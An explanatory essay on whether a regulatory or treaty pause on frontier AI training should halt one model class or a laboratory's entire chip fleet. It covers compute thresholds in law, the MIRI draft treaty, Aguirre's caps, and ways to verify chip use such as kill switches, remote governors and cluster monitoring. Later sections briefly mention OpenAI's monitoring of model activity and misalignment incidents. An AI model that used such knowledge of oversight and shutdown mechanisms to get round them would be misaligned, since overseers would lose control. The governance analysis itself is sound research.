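# Compute reallocation and pauses on frontier AI training: should a stop on one model class cover the whole fleet?

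## What a restriction on frontier training restricts

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, called laboratories, build them using very large stocks of specialised chips. A regulator or laboratory worried about one of these models can stop work on it, as happened several times in 2026. The laboratory still has the chips and can, within limits, use them to serve customers or train another model, which is called reallocation. A stop on one model may do little more than change the order of a laboratory's work if it can reallocate chips freely, but if it could not reallocate them at all, a stop would be so expensive that few people would dare to impose one.

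What the chips supply goes by the name of compute. The word covers both the capacity to calculate and the amount of calculation done, and in ordinary business use it is wider still: the definition in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) takes in chips, data centres and power. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as the multiplication of two numbers. Speed is a number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. All the chips that a laboratory owns or rents, at whatever site, make up its fleet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a figure it converted from the electric power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as the common yardstick.)

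### How one fleet divides

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values. Chips run the model on huge amounts of text and code, the model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can write, translate and program to some degree, though not reliably.

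Reinforcement learning (RL) builds on that result. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing faulty software. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that whatever led to high scores becomes more common. Much of the machine time in RL goes into running the model to produce these attempts.

Inference is running a trained model without changing its parameters. It is external when the model answers a customer's question, and internal when the laboratory's own staff use the model to write code or produce artificial training data for its successor. The chips do much the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is who benefits.

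AI laboratories spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for which they could estimate both total R&D compute spending and the part that went to final runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before the company committed to them, and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than computation. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

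The best public evidence on how compute is divided between research and customers is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at most $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, went on serving paying customers, a figure based on reported costs. The outlet estimates that free users of Claude accounted for at most another $640 million, about 7%, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for at most 44%. Spending on them more than doubled over the year, while spending on research and internal use rose about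 fivefold.

The hardware does not fix these proportions. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity "to train and run Claude", with no part set aside for either. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's software for assigning work to different types of chip at different cloud providers took years of investment.

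If final training runs take the same share of R&D compute at Anthropic as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, they account for roughly 6 to 15% of Anthropic's total compute spending. An order that halted every final run would then leave at least 85% of that spending in place, even before Anthropic reassigned any chips. This is only an illustration, because the companies differ and Anthropic's 66% includes internal use that has little to do with research. Halting final runs would also set a laboratory back by more than their share of spending suggests, because a final run combines the results of a year's experiments into a usable model.

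### What the laws count

Legislators have used training compute to identify frontier models. The European Union set the lowest threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and places additional obligations on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, attached reporting requirements to models above 10^26 FLOP.

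California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), RL or other material modification. A model that ends pretraining at 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore crosses the threshold if RL adds another 2 × 10^25.

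A developer in California that crosses the threshold must publish a governance framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must update their framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen's summary of the statute.

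New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the second test mentioned in older descriptions, a training cost above $100 million, no longer applies. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified old one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that large developers, again those with revenue over $500 million, must also establish and publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely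 with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026.

Under these rules, a laboratory whose training run passes 10^26 FLOP must give certain documents to the authorities and the public, but the run can continue. The California Legislature's stated intent in *California SB 53* (2025) is "to create more transparency". Some proposals go further. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that companies should notify the government before a frontier run, that regulators might eventually have to approve such runs in advance, and that the authorities should halt runs that fail to meet the standards. The EU, California and New York statutes adopted a compute threshold but not Belfield's proposed power to halt runs.

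It helps to know what these numbers mean in chips. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with a simple formula:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours. At their assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that costs between $170 million and $340 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 47 days. A fleet as large as OpenAI's would need less than three days if it could all work on one run, which in practice it could not. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth of the time and money.

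For RL, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 5 to 20% in their main calculation, because so much of RL consists of running the model. By the same formula, a given number of FLOP at 10% utilisation occupies the chips two and a half times as long as it would in pretraining at 25%. A FLOP count therefore understates how much of a fleet RL takes up, and two laboratories with the same total under the law may have used very different amounts of machine time to reach it.

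Inference does not count toward the thresholds. Ansari reviewed the European, federal US and British threshold regimes and found that all of them attached their obligations to training compute and none to inference. The definitions in California and New York have the same form. A laboratory could run a finished model on a million chips for a year without adding anything to its total. The boundary between training and inference is less natural than it looks, because on a plain reading of the Californian definition, a model's attempt at a programming task counts during RL training but not when the model does the same task for a customer. Generating synthetic data to train a successor is harder to classify, since the model is technically running inference and the work is not on Orrick's list of what counts.

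The thresholds measure only training, so they don't cover what chips do once a developer moves them to inference. New York's law goes further. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on models that others developed is not a frontier developer under the law, however many chips it runs. Ansari objects that developers can now get more capability from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, so inference matters more than it did when governments set the thresholds.

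### Amounts of compute and levels of ability

Regulators worry about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is a stand-in for that. A capability threshold, which Belfield concedes would be more direct, sets a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even deployed it, and by then somebody may have stolen or misused it. Developers know the size of a planned run before it starts. Belfield adds that a compute threshold spares smaller developers, since only a few companies can afford a run above it, and those companies can also afford the paperwork.

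A compute threshold covers large models that turn out to be harmless and misses smaller ones that turn out to be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged the second problem in their statute's findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A capability threshold depends on good tests and on someone running them early enough. For a stop, the difference in timing probably matters most, because an order based on FLOP can forbid a training run before it begins, while one based on capabilities can usually only interrupt a run after a test on the partly trained model has come back with a bad result.

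An authority can also name the models it wants to restrict instead of setting a threshold. A 2026 US export-control directive, to which Anthropic responded with a public statement, suspended all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a rule is simple to state, but it restricts access to finished models, and therefore inference, while the thresholds restrict training.

### How wide a stop can be

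An order must specify how far the stop extends beyond the dangerous work, whatever test it uses to identify that work. The stop can cover a single training run or a model class, which is a set of models that the order defines by training compute, measured capability or product family. More broadly, it can cover all frontier work, including experiments and internal inference that serve the next generation of models, or the whole fleet, with exceptions only for narrowly permitted uses.

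A hypothetical laboratory has 100 racks of chips. In line with Anthropic's figures, 27 serve paying customers, 7 serve free users and 66 do research and internal work. In an invented breakdown of those 66, 10 run RL on an unreleased model called Q, 15 do other work on Q and smaller models in the same family, 35 run experiments and generate data for Q's successor, and 6 do safety research on small models. A regulator orders the laboratory to halt Q until its safeguards pass a test.

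| Scope | What "halt Q" covers | Racks that stop | What those racks may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The RL run on Q | 10 | Begin a new run on one of Q's siblings, or anything else |
| One model class | All training, testing and use of Q and its siblings, apart from the safety test itself | 25 | Work on Q's successor, if the class leaves it out; serve customers |
| All frontier work | The above, plus experiments and data for the successor | 60 | Serve customers with older models; do safety research; go to another firm |
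| Whole fleet | Everything, including service to customers, apart from permitted uses | Up to 100 | Only what the order permits |

The last column matters more than the number of racks. If the restriction covers one run, the laboratory can start almost the same work the next day under another name. If it covers a class, its effect depends on whether the successor model belongs to that class. The laboratory could avoid a definition based on product family by renaming the successor, or one based on training compute by keeping the successor just under the threshold. If the regulator defines the class by capability, nobody knows whether the successor belongs until someone has trained and tested it.

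A stop on all frontier work closes that route, but someone then has to decide which experiments count as frontier work, and whether an internal coding assistant is helping to design the next model or to fix the billing system. The laboratory can also still use the 60 racks for other work. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reports, that customer demand has consistently exceeded what its chips could supply, and a laboratory in that position can earn revenue by using idle research chips to serve customers. Only a fleet-wide stop prevents the laboratory from reassigning the racks, but it also cuts off customers who had nothing to do with Q.

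Anthropic's disclosed stops are at the narrow end of the range. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company delayed training one powerful new model over security concerns. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (Világgazdaság, 2026), from the Hungarian business daily, reports that the company postponed training its next generation by at least six weeks, to January. Neither article describes the delay as covering the servers used for customers.

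Supporters of a fleet-wide stop argue that a narrower one only frees the chips for other work, some of which, such as experiments for Q's successor, leads back to the danger that prompted the stop. Those who would stop only the model class of concern reply that laboratories can tolerate a narrower stop, and governments can bring themselves to order one, because the rest of the fleet keeps earning revenue.

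## The case for stopping the whole fleet

The argument for a fleet-wide stop starts from what a laboratory would do with the chips that a narrower stop had freed. Different authors supply different parts of it. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Chips are interchangeable. Those that train one model can train another, run experiments or serve customers.
2. A laboratory will put freed chips to their next-best use, because it has already paid for them and has more work than chips.
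3. Much of that use advances the same capabilities that prompted the stop.
4. An outsider can confirm that chips are off more easily than what running chips are doing.
5. So a stop on one model class mostly moves the dangerous work to another part of the fleet, and only a stop on the whole fleet reliably prevents it.

The case for stopping the whole fleet depends mostly on the claim that the next-best use of the freed chips advances the same capabilities as the halted training. If a laboratory used those chips only to answer customers' questions, it could reallocate all of them the same day and the stop would still achieve its purpose.

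In the hypothetical laboratory with 100 racks, a stop on Q's model class frees 25 racks, while another 35 work on Q's successor. If the laboratory gives all 25 to the successor, that project has 60 racks, 71% more than before, and the stop speeds up the development of Q's replacement. If it uses all 25 to serve customers, the successor gains nothing. Laboratories seem strongly inclined to put compute into research. Even when customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, its spending on research and internal use grew much faster than its spending on serving them.

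Even chips that serve customers can help build the next model. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, a laboratory could train on logs of its customers' sessions, or have an outside company use its model to generate training data and send back the best of it. The group proposes forbidding both practices, which would require someone to check that laboratories comply.

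If outside inspectors could reliably tell experiments for Q's successor from ordinary customer traffic, a government could ban the experiments and let the customer traffic continue, without stopping the fleet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside signals such as power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it, although physical access to the data centre can often make up for missing technology.

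It is much simpler to check that a chip is off than to check what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that once chips are together in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. They treat complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when monitoring leaves doubts. Shutdown works only for chips whose location the inspectors know, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the purpose of better verification is to make it unnecessary.

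So someone who accepts only the claim about capabilities has a reason to stop all frontier work, not just work on one model class. To justify stopping the whole fleet, they also need to believe that nobody can check which work is frontier work.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty and comment on each article. MIRI is a research group that thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) is likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and a technical body would run inspections.

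The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only impose duties on developers who exceed them. The cap would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for capability, and they set the cap low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

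Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Between 10^22 FLOP and the cap, a developer would need permission. It would have to show the technical body all its training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present at the facility, and either could refuse. If monitoring then found worrying capabilities, the technical body could pause that run or a whole class of runs. Even a treaty this strict would therefore include model-class pauses.

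The draft agreement sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed when it took effect. It counts any such training as post-training, so the cap covers both fine-tuning and RL. Without this cap, a laboratory could obey the ban on large new models and reallocate the freed chips to RL on its best old one. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from running them, but it could still limit how much anyone improves them.

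A fixed cap would also limit capabilities less as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years' time would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. This is an alternative to solving the problem of experiments by stopping the whole fleet, since the treaty would ban the dangerous research and let the chips keep running.

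To enforce these rules, the coalition would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have 120 days to place such clusters in declared facilities. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, assuming a fast number format and 50% utilisation, could reach 10^22 FLOP, where permission becomes necessary, in about a week and 10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level, in about two years. Someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the first limit, but would need more than two years to reach the second. Owners couldn't avoid monitoring by spreading chips over several cabinets, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast enough links or work on a task together.

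Most of the world's AI chips would stay on under this treaty. Companies could keep running existing models, such as current versions of ChatGPT. Developers could build AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, and the technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits. Scher and colleagues agree that it is easier to verify that a chip is off, but they would require owners to power chips off only where the technical body judged that its methods could not rule out prohibited work.

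Scher and colleagues also considered shutting off every AI chip. They worried that a country with chips on hand could have a short breakout time, the interval between deciding to build superintelligence in defiance of the treaty and succeeding. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and the means of making them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided that this delay did not clearly justify shutting off every chip, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. Switching chips off would add much less delay than destroying them, since their owner could switch them on again.

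Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the permission to run existing models. It depends on their judgement, as of August 2025, that those models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement has to be made again for each newer model. If a model can substantially automate AI research, running it can advance the frontier without any further training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

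### Limits on speed

A cap on total FLOP applies to a training run, so somebody has to decide what counts as training and where one run ends and the next begins. A cap on a cluster's speed avoids both questions, because of a simple relation:

total FLOP = speed in FLOP/s × time in seconds

A cluster capped at 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 H100s at peak, needs at least 11.6 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than three years to perform 10^26. The limit is the same for pretraining, RL, generating synthetic data and answering customers, so a laboratory cannot evade it by renaming the work or moving the chips to another task. The cap also slows harmless work as much as dangerous work.

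MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, already works this way. It is meant to make a prohibited training run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worth attempting. Under the draft, the technical body could also throttle chips in monitored facilities to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

But a speed limit on each cluster does not limit a laboratory that has many clusters. To cover the whole fleet, an order would have to cap the clusters' combined speed or prevent them from working together.

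In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate of computation used to produce outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. He wants to prevent systems that are smarter than humans, highly autonomous and general all at once. His cap on total compute is a thousand times as high as MIRI's, and no system had reached it when he published the proposal.

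The speed limit in Aguirre's plan applies to each AI system separately, so it hardly restricts a company's whole fleet. Aguirre defines a system as connected neural networks and other software, and measures its speed by dividing the compute that goes into its next output by the time since the previous one. The cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at peak. A company with a fleet the size of OpenAI's, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could therefore run about 17 separate systems at once, each at the cap.

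Another of Aguirre's provisions comes closer to a switch for the whole fleet. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Without it, the chips would stop. Aguirre intends this as routine licensing, but a government that had the system could quickly impose a fleet-wide stop.

His accounting rules also cover some forms of reallocation. A model's total includes the compute used to fine-tune it and to prepare its data. If a laboratory trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, the small model's total also includes the compute used to train the large one. A laboratory therefore could not use distillation to stay under the cap.

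Aguirre's rules do not count the compute used for trial models that a person decides to discard towards the total for the model the laboratory keeps. For anyone worried about reallocation, this exception leaves a large gap, because little of a laboratory's R&D compute spending goes on final training runs. A laboratory could move chips from a forbidden run to a year of experiments and use the lessons in its next model without adding the discarded trials to that model's total.

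That gap matters less to Aguirre because he wants companies to reallocate their resources, including chips, as long as the models they build stay below his caps. He expects them to make smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised, and he thinks the industry would remain enormous. His example of how to carry out the plan begins with a pause on new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, with everything below that line still allowed.

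| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP, including data preparation and any larger model used for distillation |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 FLOP | No separate limit, but it adds to the model's total |
| Limits tied to speed | Clusters above about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s must be in monitored facilities | 10^20 FLOP/s for any one AI system; clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission |
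| What chips may still do | Run existing models, train small ones, and do approved medical, driving and safety work | Train and run models below the caps, subject to licensing and liability rules |

Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, as a plan that sends all frontier development through a single international entity and relies on categorical prohibitions. He endorses it, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, list on-site inspectors, kill switches, developer licences and official approval before training among those in *A Narrow Path*. Miotti also co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a separate draft whose main provision bans developing AI systems that exceed a compute limit. Both plans target frontier development,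 and a ban on development does not by itself require anyone to turn off the chips that serve customers.

### A pause without preparation

The AI Futures Project describes one situation in which most chips might really have to go off. It thinks the United States could pause its own companies with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors inside the companies, backed by whistleblowers and harsh penalties, could enforce that. An agreement between countries needs stronger proof, because each government would suspect the other of helping its companies to cheat. If nobody had prepared, the group writes, each country might have to temporarily shut down "the large majority of their GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.)

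The group makes this point only briefly, hedges it with "might," and doesn't estimate how long such a shutdown would last. It says governments could avoid one by developing the means to modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view about monitoring. Current technology for remote checks probably has security holes, so they think verification would require either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay off until the technology matures.

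These passages make a good case for a fleet-wide stop as an emergency measure. Two governments that agree to a pause cannot have inspectors in every data centre the next day, and if each expects the other to fit in one last large training run, the pause may collapse before the inspectors arrive. Under a fleet-wide stop, the governments could at least use satellites and electricity meters to confirm that the largest known sites had shut down. The case weakens as inspectors arrive and learn to check what the chips are doing.

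### Harmless and protective work

The main objection is that a fleet-wide stop halts much work that endangers nobody. In the hypothetical laboratory, 34 racks serve customers and 6 do safety research on small models. A full shutdown would stop those 40 racks to make sure the other 60 did no frontier work. Hospitals and software companies that relied on the laboratory's older models would immediately lose them. The shutdown would also stop some work that reduces risk. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, for experiments or for monitoring models in use.

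People who favour strict limits reply that the world can recover from a delay but not from an uncontrollable superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that curing diseases will take longer without superhuman AI, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later if humanity waited until it could build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues add that governments insist on stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds the case for restraint quite strong, despite what people alive today could lose from delay.

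They are also sceptical about exempting whatever a laboratory calls safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a regulator would know less about the mixture than the company. The Project would therefore make companies publish the work, so that they gain no private advantage from it. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that a short pause would be enough if AI systems did the safety research, because early systems might be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem.

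The reply about delay is a strong argument against building more capable systems if the danger is anywhere near as large as Scher and colleagues believe. It is a much weaker argument for switching off a chip that runs last year's model for a hospital. That chip adds little to the risk of superintelligence unless somebody diverts it or the model is good at AI research, and switching it off would affect patients immediately. To justify doing so, a supporter of the fleet-wide stop has to rely on the claim that inspectors cannot tell what the chip is doing.

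Exemptions for hospitals and safety researchers would reduce the harm of a full shutdown but make it harder to verify. Once some chips may run, inspectors have to check that those chips are doing only the permitted work, a difficult task that a full shutdown is meant to avoid. A government could confine exempt work to small clusters with slow connections, where cheating would achieve little, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody had joined the clusters together.

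## The case for stopping only the model class of concern

People who would stop only Q and the other models in its class argue that if the danger lies in what a model can do, an order should restrict models with that ability and leave the rest of the fleet alone. A chip that runs last year's model for a translation service does not become more dangerous because the chip beside it is training Q. The two chips may differ only in the models on them.

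A model's safeguards matter as well as its ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. On his view, a stop works like an order to repair a faulty aircraft type. The developer fixes Q's safeguards, shows that they work and resumes, while the translation service stays open.

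The number of chips does matter in that it limits how many copies of a model can run at once, and a thousand copies can do more damage than one. That is a reason to limit the chips that run Q, but it gives little reason to limit chips that run something else.

### What a cheaper stop makes possible

A government can order a cheap stop on weaker evidence than an expensive one. Let p be the probability that a model would cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, e the fraction of it that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of the stop. A stop is worth ordering when

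p × e × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping Q's class costs 1 unit and prevents half the harm, while stopping the whole fleet costs 10 units and prevents all of it. If the harm would cost 1,000 units, the class stop is worth ordering once p exceeds 0.2%, and the fleet-wide stop only once p exceeds 1%. The fleet-wide stop becomes the better choice above 1.8%. A regulator with early, ambiguous test results would therefore often have grounds for the class stop but not the fleet-wide one.

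By the same arithmetic, the argument fails in two cases. If reallocation reduced the class stop's effectiveness to below 10%, the fleet-wide stop would be worth ordering at a lower probability than the class stop, despite its cost. The fleet-wide stop is also the better choice when the potential harm is very large. If H is a million units, for example, p only has to exceed 0.0018%. Someone who thinks Q could lead to human extinction will care much more about a stop's effectiveness than its cost, and will favour the class stop only if persuaded that governments would never order the fleet-wide one.

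Lost income is a large part of the cost of a stop. The hypothetical laboratory earns its revenue from 27 racks. A fleet-wide stop ends that revenue on the first day, while a stop on Q's class leaves most of it intact and frees 25 more racks that could serve customers with older models. Under the narrower stop, the laboratory can pay its staff and suppliers for months, so it has less reason to fight the next order in court. It also has less reason to hide a bad test result, since it would lose one product rather than the whole company.

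Customers would also notice a narrower stop less. A government could stop companies from building anything more powerful while people went on using today's services exactly as before. Many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

Politicians have resisted even mild proposals. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he did not ask companies to halt training. President Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the proposals fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.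 Both governments therefore seem unlikely to switch off whole fleets. But their dismissal of this modest proposal also counts against the idea that modest proposals win acceptance.

A stop that does little harm to a developer's business may also restrain it very little. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is more troubling for supporters of narrow stops. It models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continued. Eli Lifland, of the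 AI Futures Project, thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

### The work that should end a stop

Before a temporary stop can end, somebody has to show that the model is safe enough to continue, and that usually takes chips. Researchers have to run Q to learn how it behaves, train small models to try out a remedy, and then test Q again. A shutdown without exceptions would stop this work too, so the laboratory would learn nothing more about Q during the shutdown.

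When OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and collect evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also gave safety work priority in the move to more secure systems. Developers can also reassign staff. During Anthropic's delay, dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

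Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI reliably act as people intend. If Lifland is right, keeping research chips on is still useful, but the research is unlikely to justify ending the stop soon.

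Some of the chips also protect people from other AI systems. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring system inspects activity inside a model as it works and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators, and that this adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored. A laboratory that kept any model in service during a stop would also need chips for this monitoring. And if one country shut down its whole fleet, its defenders would lose their AI tools while attackers elsewhere kept theirs.

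Supporters of a fleet-wide stop can exempt safety and defence, as the MIRI draft does in part. But each exemption allows more chips to be used, and with enough exemptions a fleet-wide stop looks much like a stop on all frontier work. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether a laboratory should have to justify each use that continues, as under a fleet-wide stop, or the regulator should have to identify each use that ends, as under a class stop.

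### From the 2023 letter to safety cases

The best-known call for a pause covered only one class of model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter states that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". It also asked laboratories to refocus their research on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, so its signatories wanted companies to reallocate their resources.

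The letter gave no test for "more powerful". It called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority inspect and audit the most capable projects, while companies and open-source developers remained free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It warned that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would take attention away from the most capable ones.

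Companies later adopted this approach in their own safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies it covers commit a developer to evaluate a model, typically during training and before and after deployment, and to halt development or deployment if the model's safeguards are too weak for the risk. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the precautions also depend on the model's stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse once customers have it.

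OpenAI's rules of August 2026 applied to a class of models defined by ability. The company required its stricter monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. After finding that its newer Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The requirement did not cover weaker models on the same fleet.

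On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's proposal applies such arguments earlier, to training rather than deployment.

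Under such a rule, the RL run on Q would stop unless the laboratory could make a good case for continuing, so a regulator would not have to prove that Q is dangerous. The other 90 racks could keep running. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

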